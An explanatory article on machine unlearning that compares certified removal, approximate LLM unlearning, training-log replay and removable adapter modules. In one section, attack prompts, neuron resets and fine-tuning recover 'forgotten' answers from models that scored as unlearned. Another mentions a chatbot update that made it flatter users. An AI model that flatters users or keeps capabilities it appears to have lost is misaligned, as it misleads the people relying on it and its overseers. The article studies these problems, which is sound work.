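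In practice the budget lasts much longer, because the operator can compute a bound for each actual removal. Guo and colleagues found these bounds were several orders of magnitude below the worst case. They tested the method on a million photographs of scenes. They extracted the features with a network trained on other, public pictures and certified only the linear classifier on top. With accuracy reduced from 88.6% to 83.3%, the model supported more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

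That is 1% of the data, but it may not be enough for a whole update, because the worst-case bound for a group removed in one correction grows with the square of the group's size. For 5,000 examples, the bound is about 25 million times the bound for one. It grows this quickly because the correction relies on curvature measured only at the starting weights, even when it moves the weights far. Unusual examples also use up more of the budget. When the researchers ranked handwritten digits by how far removal moved the weights, oddly shaped ones came first. This matters for updates because they often consist of material that the model had not seen before. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues more generally that Newton-based guarantees weaken when the removed data are not a random sample, because the remaining data then differ systematically from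 the original set.

### A long series of deletions

Under Guo and colleagues' method, errors accumulate until the operator has to retrain. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) introduced a way to stop the accumulation. After each request, the operator starts from the last saved weights, takes a few steps of gradient descent on the current data, and adds random noise to the copy it publishes.

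The errors stay small because, on a loss that curves upwards everywhere, each step shrinks the distance to the lowest point by at least a fixed factor. Suppose each step halves that distance, and one deletion moves the lowest point by a distance s. If the saved weights were s/7 away before the deletion, they are at most 8s/7 away after it, and three steps bring them back to within s/7. The operator can therefore handle any number of deletions with three steps and the same amount of noise for each.

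In this scheme, the operator releases a noisy version of the model and keeps the precise version for the next deletion. The guarantee covers only the released version, so the saved weights may still reveal the removed data to an employee or a thief. Neel and colleagues call an algorithm "perfect" if its saved state meets the guarantee too. They achieve this for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive value, by starting each update from the noisy version. This takes somewhat more computation as deletion requests accumulate. For losses that are merely convex, they could give strong guarantees only by keeping a secret state. Ginart and colleagues' definition of deletion would not allow a secret state, because it counts the operator's records as part of the model.

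The noise has an advantage over exact retraining. Someone who sees the model before and after a deletion can compare the two versions, and exact retraining doesn't prevent the difference from exposing the deleted record. Neel and colleagues cite such an attack on SISA. The noise in their own published models limits what the comparison can reveal, so a person who asks for deletion may be safer if a small trace of their record remains, hidden by the noise, than if the record is removed exactly.

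Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues asked in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021) how many deletions a model can take before it becomes useless. They measured this by deletion capacity, which *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates as the largest number of samples an operator can remove with a certificate while the expected loss on new data stays within a set margin of the best possible. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), Huang and Canonne describe the 2021 results as both positive and negative, since differentially private training allows deletion but only up to a limit. They worked out exactly where that limit lies for methods of this type.

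An algorithm that looks at the data it is removing can do better than one that relies on privacy alone. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) gives this as the reason for designing special removal methods. Even so, the number of deletions that Sekhari and colleagues could guarantee shrank as the fourth root of the number of weights grew, so a model with 16 times as many weights could lose only half as many samples. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) removed this dependence for samples deleted at random. It treats data unlike the rest as a separate, harder case, which would often include a withdrawn update.

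All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding errors build up in the stored state over a long series of deletions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, show that a model can solve the stored equations perfectly and still be too far from the model retraining would produce. They propose checking the actual numbers before each release and withholding any model whose distance from the retrained one they cannot bound. For a series of deletions, their method works on a linear layer on top of a frozen network, including a network with 3 billion parameters.

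### Why convexity mattered

On a bowl-shaped loss, the size of the gradient limits how far the weights can be from the lowest point. If the curvature is at least 0.5 everywhere and the leftover gradient is 0.01, that distance is at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Training without the removed data leads to the same lowest point from any starting weights.

A neural network's loss has many minima. Suppose that, with the removed example gone, the loss for a single weight is (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and +1. Training starts at −0.1 and, without the example, ends at −1. With the example, an early step moved the weight to +0.1, and training ended at +1. The gradient of the remaining data is exactly zero there, so a certificate based on the gradient would report a perfect removal, even though training without the example would have given −1. The example's whole effect was to determine which minimum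 training reached, and the final gradient can't reveal this because it is zero at both.

Guo and colleagues listed such losses as unsupported. The size of the Hessian is also a problem, because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, get around the shape of the loss by not relying on it. Their method is noisy fine-tuning on the retained data:

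1. The operator shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most C₀.
2. At each step the operator computes the gradient on the retained data, cuts it to a length of at most C₁, moves the weights and adds random noise.
3. After enough noisy steps, the operator fine-tunes normally to restore accuracy.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the model trained on everything and the other from a model trained without the removed data. After the first step, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. With a learning rate γ, the gradients can add at most 2γC₁ to this gap at each step, whatever the loss function. Because the gap is bounded, enough noise makes the two runs hard to distinguish. Normal fine-tuning afterwards cannot undo the guarantee, because it does not use the removed data.

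This is attractive for the problem of twenty updates. Koloskova and colleagues put no restriction on how the operator trained the original model, so it doesn't matter that updates eight to twenty built on the seventh. The operator needs only the remaining data, not old checkpoints or separate constituent models.

The definition guarantees only that the result resembles a retrained model *that has gone through the same noisy procedure*, which could be a bad model. For example, a procedure that overwrote every weight with random numbers would meet the definition with ε = 0. So the model's accuracy afterwards and the computation needed to reach it matter as much as ε.

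The first tests used tiny networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers removed a random tenth of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, certified removal reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% in 23 passes, compared with 30. The savings were smaller when the researchers put a small trainable network on top of a frozen one that had learned from public pictures. On the 100-class version, certified removal reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes and retraining in 34. Differentially private training did not get past 20% within 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

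That last failure occurs because privacy losses add up over a group. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) explains that training private enough to hide a change of m records also allows the removal of any m records. To cover an update of 5,000 examples at ε = 1, an operator would need ε = 0.0002 for each example, which would require enough noise to severely degrade most models.

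It is unclear where the savings in the CIFAR-10 experiment come from. In the run whose settings Koloskova and colleagues report, a penalty on large weights halves the weights at every noisy step. After 30 steps, less than a billionth of the original weights remains, and the added noise is far larger. Accuracy drops almost to zero, then overtakes that of retraining within about one pass through the data. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived. Perhaps some did, but the noisy weights may just have been a better starting point than the usual random ones.

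An argument in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The guarantee holds for any two starting models, including when one of them is random. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses some accuracy target 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 it misses the target at most about 27% of the time from random weights, after the same number of steps. Starting from random weights is retraining, so a guarantee this general cannot offer both good accuracy and a large saving in computation.

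Dolgova and Stich also found that the noise does more damage in a larger network. On a small vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps. Each step adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the noise level from the run above, that length is about 35 for 20,000 weights and about 7,900 for a billion.

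Their remedy is to add the noise to one block of weights at a time and to replace the worst-case distance between the two starting models with a measured one. They measure how far apart the models end up by training ten pairs with matching random seeds, one of each pair on the full data and the other with some of the data replaced. After they removed one class of CIFAR-10, the model scored 83.4% on test images, against 86.1% for a retrained one, and the removal took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

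The certificate then holds only if the measured distance covers the removal being made. The operator has to measure again when the type of removal changes, and each measurement requires training without the data, which the method was supposed to avoid. An operator who expects many similar requests could spread that work across them. For a single faulty update out of twenty, retraining once would be simpler.

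Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to each record, so ordinary records need less. For noisy training, it gives a full proof only for ridge regression, a kind of linear model, and names training in deep networks as the main obstacle. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to a model that learns one task after another, which is the closest match to a deployed model that is constantly updated. The bound must then hold after every step of every sequence of tasks and deletions. The paper finds that preserving earlier tasks conflicts with certified removal in this setting, whereas the two goals are usually aligned when the dataset is fixed.

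### Unlearning without a bound

Nobody has a useful certificate for all the weights of a large language model, so operators who want to remove something from one use approximate unlearning. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text, where ordinary training would lower it, and so makes the model less likely to produce that text. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods notoriously unstable at scale and say they often damage unrelated abilities.

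The one-weight model shows part of the problem with gradient ascent. After updates A and B the weight was 6, and the right answer without A was 5. Gradient ascent on A, whose target was 4, pushes the weight away from 4, to 7, then 8.5, then 10.75. Each step takes the weight further from 5, and nothing in the method stops it.

Preference-based methods limit how strongly training pushes the model away from an unwanted answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to make that answer less likely than a reference copy of the model does, and the pressure fades once the answer is much less likely than in the reference. This slows the model's collapse, but training still moves the model away from an answer rather than towards the counterfactual model.

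A method that sees only the model and the data to be forgotten may be unable to find the model that training without that data would have produced. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove limits of this kind from the fact that different datasets can produce the same model. For example, the numbers 4 and 10 have an average of 7, and so do 4, 7 and 10. Removing the 4 changes the first average to 10 and the second to 8.5. No procedure can be right in both cases if it is given only the 7 and the instruction to forget the 4. To find the right average, the operator would have had to keep a count of the data, which ordinary training throws away.

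The best argument for these methods is practical. They work on an existing model, they take minutes or hours, and for many purposes it may be enough that the model stops producing certain output, which experiments can test.

### How much comes back

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, is among the clearest tests. The researchers also presented it on Microsoft's research blog in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not exist, the model could only have learned about them from this training. The researchers then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

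They compared six methods. Two add something to the model's input and leave its weights alone. The other four change the weights: NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. The main score, Forget Quality, measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained without those authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so 0.999 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models, not that 99.9% of the information is gone.

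The two input-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 for 2 authors and almost zero for 20. The other four did much better, and the researchers attacked them with prompts designed to recover the forgotten answers. Another language model judged whether each reply revealed the answer. The recovery rates are based on 40 questions about 2 authors and eight types of attack.

| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
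|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |

The best method lowered the recovery rate by less than 15 percentage points. A method could score nearly perfectly on the benchmark while three in four attacks still succeeded.

The exact rates may be unreliable. The judge counted a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven; two of the other three were plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. The table also uses a model that had unlearned nothing as its comparison. A model that had never been trained on the two authors would be a better comparison, since some answers are easy to guess. The study's own example of a recovered fact is that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Guessing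 probably inflates all five rates, so it is hard to say how much information is left. Plain questions translated into seven other languages drew out a forgotten answer only 2.95% of the time, by a different measure, so the result depends heavily on how one asks.

Evidence from inside the models is less open to the objection about guessing. Anthropic published research on 25 November 2026 that covered 23 unlearned models, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researchers tested the models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Some scored close to 25%, no better than chance, when they had to pick a letter. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still came first for most of the questions the model had been able to answer before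 unlearning. In some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour returned suppressed answers to first place.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by reading answers from the models' hidden states, the intermediate results of their calculations. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers by allowing small weight changes after unlearning. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or a method similar to the Newton correction recovered the removed class in a way that a retrained model did not, while models given ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data stayed close to the retrained one. They also prove that certified removal limits such recovery.

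Hidden knowledge is a problem in a constantly updated model even if nobody attacks it. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models' accuracy on other lost facts, which could not be inferred from the first group, returned to 88% of its original level. An operator who suppresses the seventh update and then trains on related material in the twenty-first might accidentally restore part of the seventh.

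### Removing data or removing behaviour

An operator who withdraws a faulty update usually wants a behaviour to stop. Getting closer to the counterfactual model, which has been the target so far, may not achieve this, because that model may behave the same way.

Suppose that update A pulls a weight towards 4, and that ten later updates do the same. If the weight starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway to 4, it ends at 3.998. Without A, it ends at 3.996. Removing A exactly, leaving no trace, changes almost nothing because the other updates have the same effect. Similarly, if the seventh update made a chatbot flatter people by rewarding answers that users liked, and later updates used similar ratings, the chatbot could still flatter people after the seventh was perfectly deleted.

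Cooper and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They distinguish removing information from a model's training data from suppressing the model's outputs, and argue that neither can substitute for the other. A generative model can combine what it learned from the remaining data to produce the output someone wanted removed. Koloskova and colleagues similarly distinguish unlearning particular data points, which their certificate covers, from unlearning a concept, such as everything about Harry Potter.

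The mismatch is worst when the operator has found only part of the bad data. Goel and colleagues study this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), where the operator can identify only some of the manipulated training examples. If there are 1,000 and the operator finds 100, retraining without the 100 produces a model that has still learned from the other 900. This fully meets the definition of exact unlearning. They found that most existing methods, including retraining from scratch, removed the harm only when most of the manipulated data had been identified. One approximate method, which weakens the weights that matter most to the known bad examples, had limited success when only a small portion had been identified. It can remove more of the harm than retraining because it also disturbs what the model learned from the unidentified examples, which is a deliberate departure from the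 counterfactual model.

In corrective unlearning, a cruder method can therefore remove the effects of a poisoned or faulty update better than exact removal does, even though exact removal is the standard that approximate methods try to reach when a person withdraws consent.

The other side replies that deleting data is at least well defined. The operator can list the records, and that list determines which model training without them would have produced, or at least how likely each possible model was. Removing a behaviour such as flattery has no such reference point. Someone has to choose the tests, and the choice can decide the result, as it did for SimNPO, which looked almost perfect on one test and failed three-quarters of the time on another. Behaviours also have no clear boundaries, so removing flattery might remove encouragement too, and no counterfactual model exists to show how much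 encouragement the operator should have kept.

That reply seems right when somebody has a claim to the data. A person who withdraws consent is owed the removal of certain records, and if the model can still infer something similar from other people's records, that is a separate complaint. The reply is much less persuasive when the aim is to correct a fault. An operator who wants to stop a chatbot from flattering users gains little from a proof that the seventh update has left no trace if the chatbot still flatters them. Nobody is likely to attack a chatbot to make it flatter them again. Suppression, though a poor way to protect a secret, could therefore be good enough here if the operator repeats the behavioural tests after every later update.

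## The case for recording a training run and replaying it without the data

When somebody has a claim to the data, an operator with a single ordinary model can still remove it exactly by training again without it. Apart from the computation, the difficulty is that two training runs normally end with different weights, so nobody can say which model the second run should have produced. A detailed enough record of the data order, random seeds and settings solves this problem, because a program can use it to repeat the run step by step and leave out only the unwanted examples. The operator needs no shards or added noise, and keeps the accuracy that SISA loses by splitting the data.

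Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built such a system and tested it on language models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

### What the operator records

A GPU usually can't hold a whole batch of a large model's training data in memory, so the training program processes the batch in small groups called microbatches, adds up their gradients and then takes one optimizer step. Before training starts, Abdullah X's system writes a fixed plan that lists every microbatch in order, with its examples, random seed, learning rate and place in the sequence of optimizer steps. During training it also writes a 32-byte log record for each microbatch.

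| Field | Bytes | Use in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the example identifiers | 8 | Checks that the log matches the list of examples |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the same step size |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to the right step |
| Number of examples | 2 | Checks the shape of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an optimizer step |
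| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged record |

A separate file lists the identifiers themselves. For the largest model, the log and this file together take up 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. They contain no training text, but an identifier can itself be personal data if it includes someone's name, so Abdullah X suggests replacing such identifiers with pseudonyms.

### How the replay works

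1. The system finds the first optimizer step that used any of the unwanted examples and loads the last checkpoint from before it. (Slicing in SISA restarts in the same way.)
2. It builds a new data store that leaves out the unwanted rows.
3. It follows the original plan from the checkpoint onwards. Wherever the plan lists a removed example, the program inserts a fixed dummy sequence with a weight of zero, which adds nothing to the loss. It never looks for the missing row.
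4. The optimizer steps at the same points as before, but skips a step if every example behind it has gone.

Abdullah X calls this trace-preserving deletion. The dummies keep every microbatch the same size, so each remaining example stays in its original position and is processed with the same random seed and learning rate.

The rule about empty steps affects the result. In the earlier momentum example, update A moves the weight to 2 and leaves a gradient of −4 in the optimizer's memory. If the operator removes update B, skipping its step leaves the weight at 2. Taking the step with a gradient of zero would move the weight to 3.8, because momentum would still apply 0.9 times A's gradient.

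For the same reason, the replay has to reproduce the optimizer's state as well as the weights. From a weight of 2, update B leads to 7.8 if the optimizer's state still includes A's gradient, but to 6 if it does not. A mismatch in that state would not matter in a finished model, but it would affect every later update if the operator kept training. Abdullah X therefore counts a replay as exact only if the weights and the optimizer's state both match to the last bit.

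The proof that the replay matches a reference run uses induction. The reference run starts from the same checkpoint and follows the same plan with the same dummies, but still has the unwanted rows in its store. Both runs process identical numbers with identical settings at each microbatch, so if their weights and optimizer states agree before a microbatch, they also agree after it. Since they agree at the checkpoint, they agree after every microbatch. This assumes that the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same bits. GPU programs often are not deterministic, so this assumption needed testing.

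### The tests on three models

Abdullah X started from public versions of two Pythia models, which are open research models, and of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The Pythia models trained for one pass over 20,256 sequences of Wikipedia text, and the Llama model trained for five passes over the 4,000 questions about invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Each run used one GPU.

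| Model | GPU | Removed at random or by author | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | RTX A6000 | 1,013 sequences (5%) | 370 s | 311 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | A100 | 1,013 sequences (5%) | 3,183 s | 3,136 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RTX A6000 | 400 questions (10%) | 1,723 s | 1,715 s |

Every replay matched its reference run exactly, including all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the largest model and its optimizer's state. Replays with nothing removed also reproduced the original models. The replays took almost as long as the original runs because all three had to start from the beginning.

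The reference run and the replay share most of their code, so a mistake in the shared part would affect both and go unnoticed. For example, if the program gave dummies the wrong weight, the two models would still be identical. The match is good evidence that the log and the reduced data store are enough to rebuild the run on these GPUs, but weaker evidence that the run itself was correct.

The tests also provide little evidence about behaviour. The Llama model gave the correct answers about the removed authors an average probability of 0.168 before the removal and 0.167 after it. It gave those about the other authors only 0.165, while a public model trained on those authors gave them 0.880. The Llama model had probably learned too little about any of the authors for forgetting to be visible. Abdullah X had not measured the model before training and draws no conclusion about behaviour.

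### "Trained without the data" describes several models

On Pythia 160M, Abdullah X compared the replay with two other ways of training that leave out the same examples. Filtering deletes those examples from their microbatches, which makes the microbatches smaller. Repacking collects the remaining examples into new, full microbatches. Both methods produced weights that differed from the replay's in all four tests. Each distance in the table is the length of the difference between the two sets of weights.

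| Sequences removed | Share of the run repeated | Distance with filtering | Distance with repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, from the middle | 80% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 41% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

A distance of 3.2 spread over 162 million weights is about 0.00025 per weight, and the distances do not show which model is better. The filtering result is still surprising because, in theory, filtering and replay add up the same gradients, since a dummy with zero weight contributes nothing. The differences presumably come from rounding and random choices that depend on microbatch size. Over a whole run, they grew as large as those from regrouping the data.

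Other choices, such as whether to average or add gradients, change the target by much more than rounding does. Suppose a batch contains two examples, a = 4 and a = 10, and the weight starts at 0, so the gradients are −4 and −10. A program that averages the gradients with a step size of 0.5 moves the weight to 3.5, as does one that adds them with a step size of 0.25. If the operator removes the first example, the averaging program moves the weight to 5 and the adding program moves it to 2.5. Abdullah X's system adds gradients so that removing an example leaves the contributions of the others unchanged.

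The operator therefore has to choose a counterfactual model before claiming to have reproduced it. By Bourtoule and colleagues' standard, the natural comparison is a fresh run on the remaining data, and an operator who had never held the unwanted rows would have filled every batch. Abdullah X instead uses replay to reproduce a run with gaps in its batches, but does not present this as the only correct choice.

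The disagreement mostly disappears when the operator removes a whole update. If no batch mixes data from two updates, all the steps of the unwanted update are empty and the replay skips them. The batches of the later updates stay full, so they don't need repacking. It is still unclear whether the operator would have chosen the same settings and data for the later updates.

### How much of the run has to be repeated

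The replay has to start before the first appearance of any unwanted example. Suppose m of them appear at random positions in a run that passes over the data once. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches, which have the same average length by symmetry. Only the first stretch is free of unwanted data, so on average the replay can skip 1/(m + 1) of the run and has to repeat

m/(m + 1)

Removing one example therefore requires replaying half the run on average, removing 20 requires replaying 95%, and removing 1,013 requires replaying 99.9%. These figures assume a checkpoint immediately before the first unwanted example. If checkpoints are further apart, the replay starts earlier and covers more of the run.

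When a training run makes repeated passes over the data, removing even one example takes a lot of computation. In a run with five passes, each example first appears during the first fifth of the run, on average a tenth of the way through. Removing it therefore means repeating an average of 90% of the run.

An update is much easier to remove than scattered examples because its data sit together in the training run. The amount of replay depends on where the update begins, not on how many examples it contains. If twenty updates take equal amounts of computation, removing the seventh means replaying thirteen, or 65% of the total. Removing the nineteenth means replaying one, or 5%. Removing the same number of examples scattered over all twenty could easily mean replaying 99.9%.

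Engineers have long done something similar over short stretches of training. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) describes how Chowdhery and colleagues handled sudden jumps in the loss while training Google's PaLM model. They went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches. When they later trained on the skipped batches, the jumps did not return. The data had caused the jumps only in combination with the model's state at that moment, which is another reason an example has no fixed effect that an operator could subtract.

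A replay could be faster if it did not recompute every gradient. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) saves the weights and gradient at every step of the original run. During the replay, it estimates the new gradient over all the data by correcting the saved one for how far the weights have moved, using an estimate of the curvature. It then subtracts the gradients of the removed examples, which are few enough to compute directly. At regular intervals, it computes the full gradient to keep the estimate accurate.

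This made retraining up to 6.5 times faster with little loss of accuracy, on models no larger than two-layer neural networks. The proof covers only strongly convex losses, and even for those DeltaGrad only approximates the retrained model. For the 1,266 steps of the Pythia 2.8B run, its saved weights and gradients would take about 14 terabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 4 megabytes for a replay log. DeltaGrad averages over the examples left in each batch, so its target is the model with weight 5 in the example above, while the target of Abdullah X's system is the one with weight 2.5.

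### Deterministic training on many machines

Abdullah X's results hold for one GPU with fixed software and settings, but companies train large models on thousands of GPUs. The obstacle is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of processors that add gradients in whatever order they finish will therefore produce slightly different sums each time.

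Developers can make training programs add gradients in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company DeepSeek wrote deterministic versions of the GPU programs for training its large models. One of these programs originally had each processor group add its gradients to a shared total as soon as they were ready. Now each group keeps a separate total, and a final step adds these totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek wanted determinism mainly to find the causes of faults, and reports that it slowed training very little.

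Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, are less optimistic. In *OpGuard*, they consider making the whole system deterministic too demanding for production, if not infeasible. The difference may arise because ByteDance has to support several training frameworks, while DeepSeek could design its programs around its own models. OpGuard instead removes the avoidable sources of variation and finds the first operation at which two runs differ by even one bit. Zhou and colleagues think that large runs can usually be repeated, though doing so is demanding.

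OpGuard has also detected more than 21 cases in which hardware silently computed a wrong number. A replay would not repeat such an error, so it would differ from the original run from that point on, even if no data were removed. An operator would have to repeat the run in full, or compare it with saved checkpoints, to tell whether a difference came from the removal or a faulty chip.

Being able to repeat a run only on the same machines may not be enough, since an operator who removes an update two years later may have replaced the GPUs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which gives the same result on the same machine, from reproducibility, which gives the same result on different hardware too. The team trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs so that anyone can repeat any single step, bit for bit, on one ordinary computer. Their software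 fixes the order of every sum and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, greatly reduced the extra computing time that reproducibility requires. They train with four-bit numbers and add up the products without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In their measurements, standard GPU arithmetic was precise enough to do this for 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications, whatever the order. Their program identifies results that are certain to be exact and computes the others more carefully. Over 200 steps, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. For the larger inputs they tested, the method made each step take 12% to 60% longer. For comparison, they cite a reported overhead of 2% for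 Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, which guarantees the same result only when the setup does not change.

These projects aimed to find faults or let others check a run. Removing data raises further problems. Donaghy and colleagues join their documents into one stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens (words or parts of words). Deleting a document would shift the boundaries of all later windows. To keep everything else in place, the operator would have to replace the document with a blank of the same length.

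Long runs also include human decisions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a model with 375 billion weights. When the loss jumped, the engineers usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases they went further back. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and got past the difficult stretch only after the engineers went back another 500 steps. The log has to include these decisions for the replay to follow the same path. But it cannot show what the engineers would have done without the unwanted data, because the loss might then have jumped at a different point or not at all.

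### When there is no log

Abdullah X's method cannot help with a model whose training nobody recorded. If only checkpoints survive, though, the operator can still get an approximate result. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) returns to an earlier checkpoint, continues training on the remaining data and adds noise to the result. The model may already have trained on the unwanted data before that checkpoint, and the noise is meant to hide any remaining influence. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the guarantee to training on random batches, including for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Rewinding takes less computation than full retraining because it repeats only the last part of the run.

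Rewinding can also work where fine-tuning from the final weights fails. In the earlier example with two minima, training that continues from the wrong minimum, +1, stays there. Restarting from −0.1, before the unwanted example moved the weight, leads to the correct minimum, −1. Restarting from +0.1, just after the example moved the weight, leads back to +1, so the checkpoint has to be early enough.

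The guarantee requires a great deal of noise because Mu and Klabjan bound only the average distance between the rewound model and a retrained one. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 in their formula, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation more than 400 times the bound on that distance. The two models would have to be extremely close for the rewound model to remain useful after the noise is added.

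In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) take a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data, fine-tune it on that data alone and record how the weights change. They then multiply this change by a factor α and subtract the result from the final model. The amount of computation depends only on how much data is to be removed. On language models, the method often did better than other approximate methods. Checkpoints from shortly before the unwanted data worked best, but one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could still be effective.

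For the seventh of twenty updates, this change is the difference between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, which the operator already has. The method is then the same subtraction that failed in the one-weight example, except that the change is multiplied by an adjustable factor, α. No single factor suits every weight of a neural network, so the operator has to choose α by testing how the model behaves.

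## The case for keeping each update in a removable module

An operator can keep an update out of the model's weights from the start, rather than dealing with it afterward through retraining, noise or replay. The operator freezes one base model, trains a small add-on module for each update, and removes an update by detaching its module. This amounts to sharding with a shared base, so it doesn't require a full-size model for every shard. It can also avoid much of SISA's loss of accuracy, because each module starts with everything the base has learned.

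An operator can detach a module in seconds, without a training log or deterministic hardware, and can reattach it later. If they suspect that the seventh of twenty updates is causing a fault, they can switch it off, see whether the fault disappears, and switch it back on if it doesn't. If OpenAI had kept each change in its sycophantic GPT-4o update in a separate module, staff could have tested combinations of the changes directly.

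### Why subtraction works for a module

An adapter is a small set of added weights that the operator trains while the base stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W + XᵀY

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. X and Y might have only 16 rows each, a number called the adapter's rank, and together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as W. Setting X or Y to zero restores the base model.

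Detaching a module subtracts its update. Subtraction failed in the one-weight example because update B started from the weight that update A had left. Suppose instead that both updates start from the frozen base, where the weight is 0, and that A's module learns a change of 2 and B's module learns a change of 5. Detaching A then leaves a weight of 5, exactly what training on B alone gives.

The operator should store the module separately instead of adding it into W, because rounding could keep a later subtraction from restoring W exactly.

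Combining the modules is harder than removing them. If three updates are each trained to move a weight from 0 to 10, adding their changes together moves it to 30. Training each module separately does not account for the others' changes, so the system needs either a fixed order in which each module builds on the earlier ones or a rule that picks the right module for each input.

### Adapters in a chain

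Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, chose a fixed order. Their system, S3T, is a variant of SISA for companies that cannot afford to interrupt a service while they retrain part of it. It has shards and slices as before, but within each shard the slices train different layers of adapters:

1. The operator trains an adapter in the top layer, the one nearest the output, on slice 1.
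2. The operator freezes that adapter and trains one in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2.
3. This continues down the model until the last adapter has trained on all the slices.

Suppose there are four slices and someone withdraws a record in slice 3. The operator switches off the third and fourth adapters. The first two never depended on slice 3, so the model can keep answering questions without any retraining. (Training from the bottom layer upwards did not converge.)

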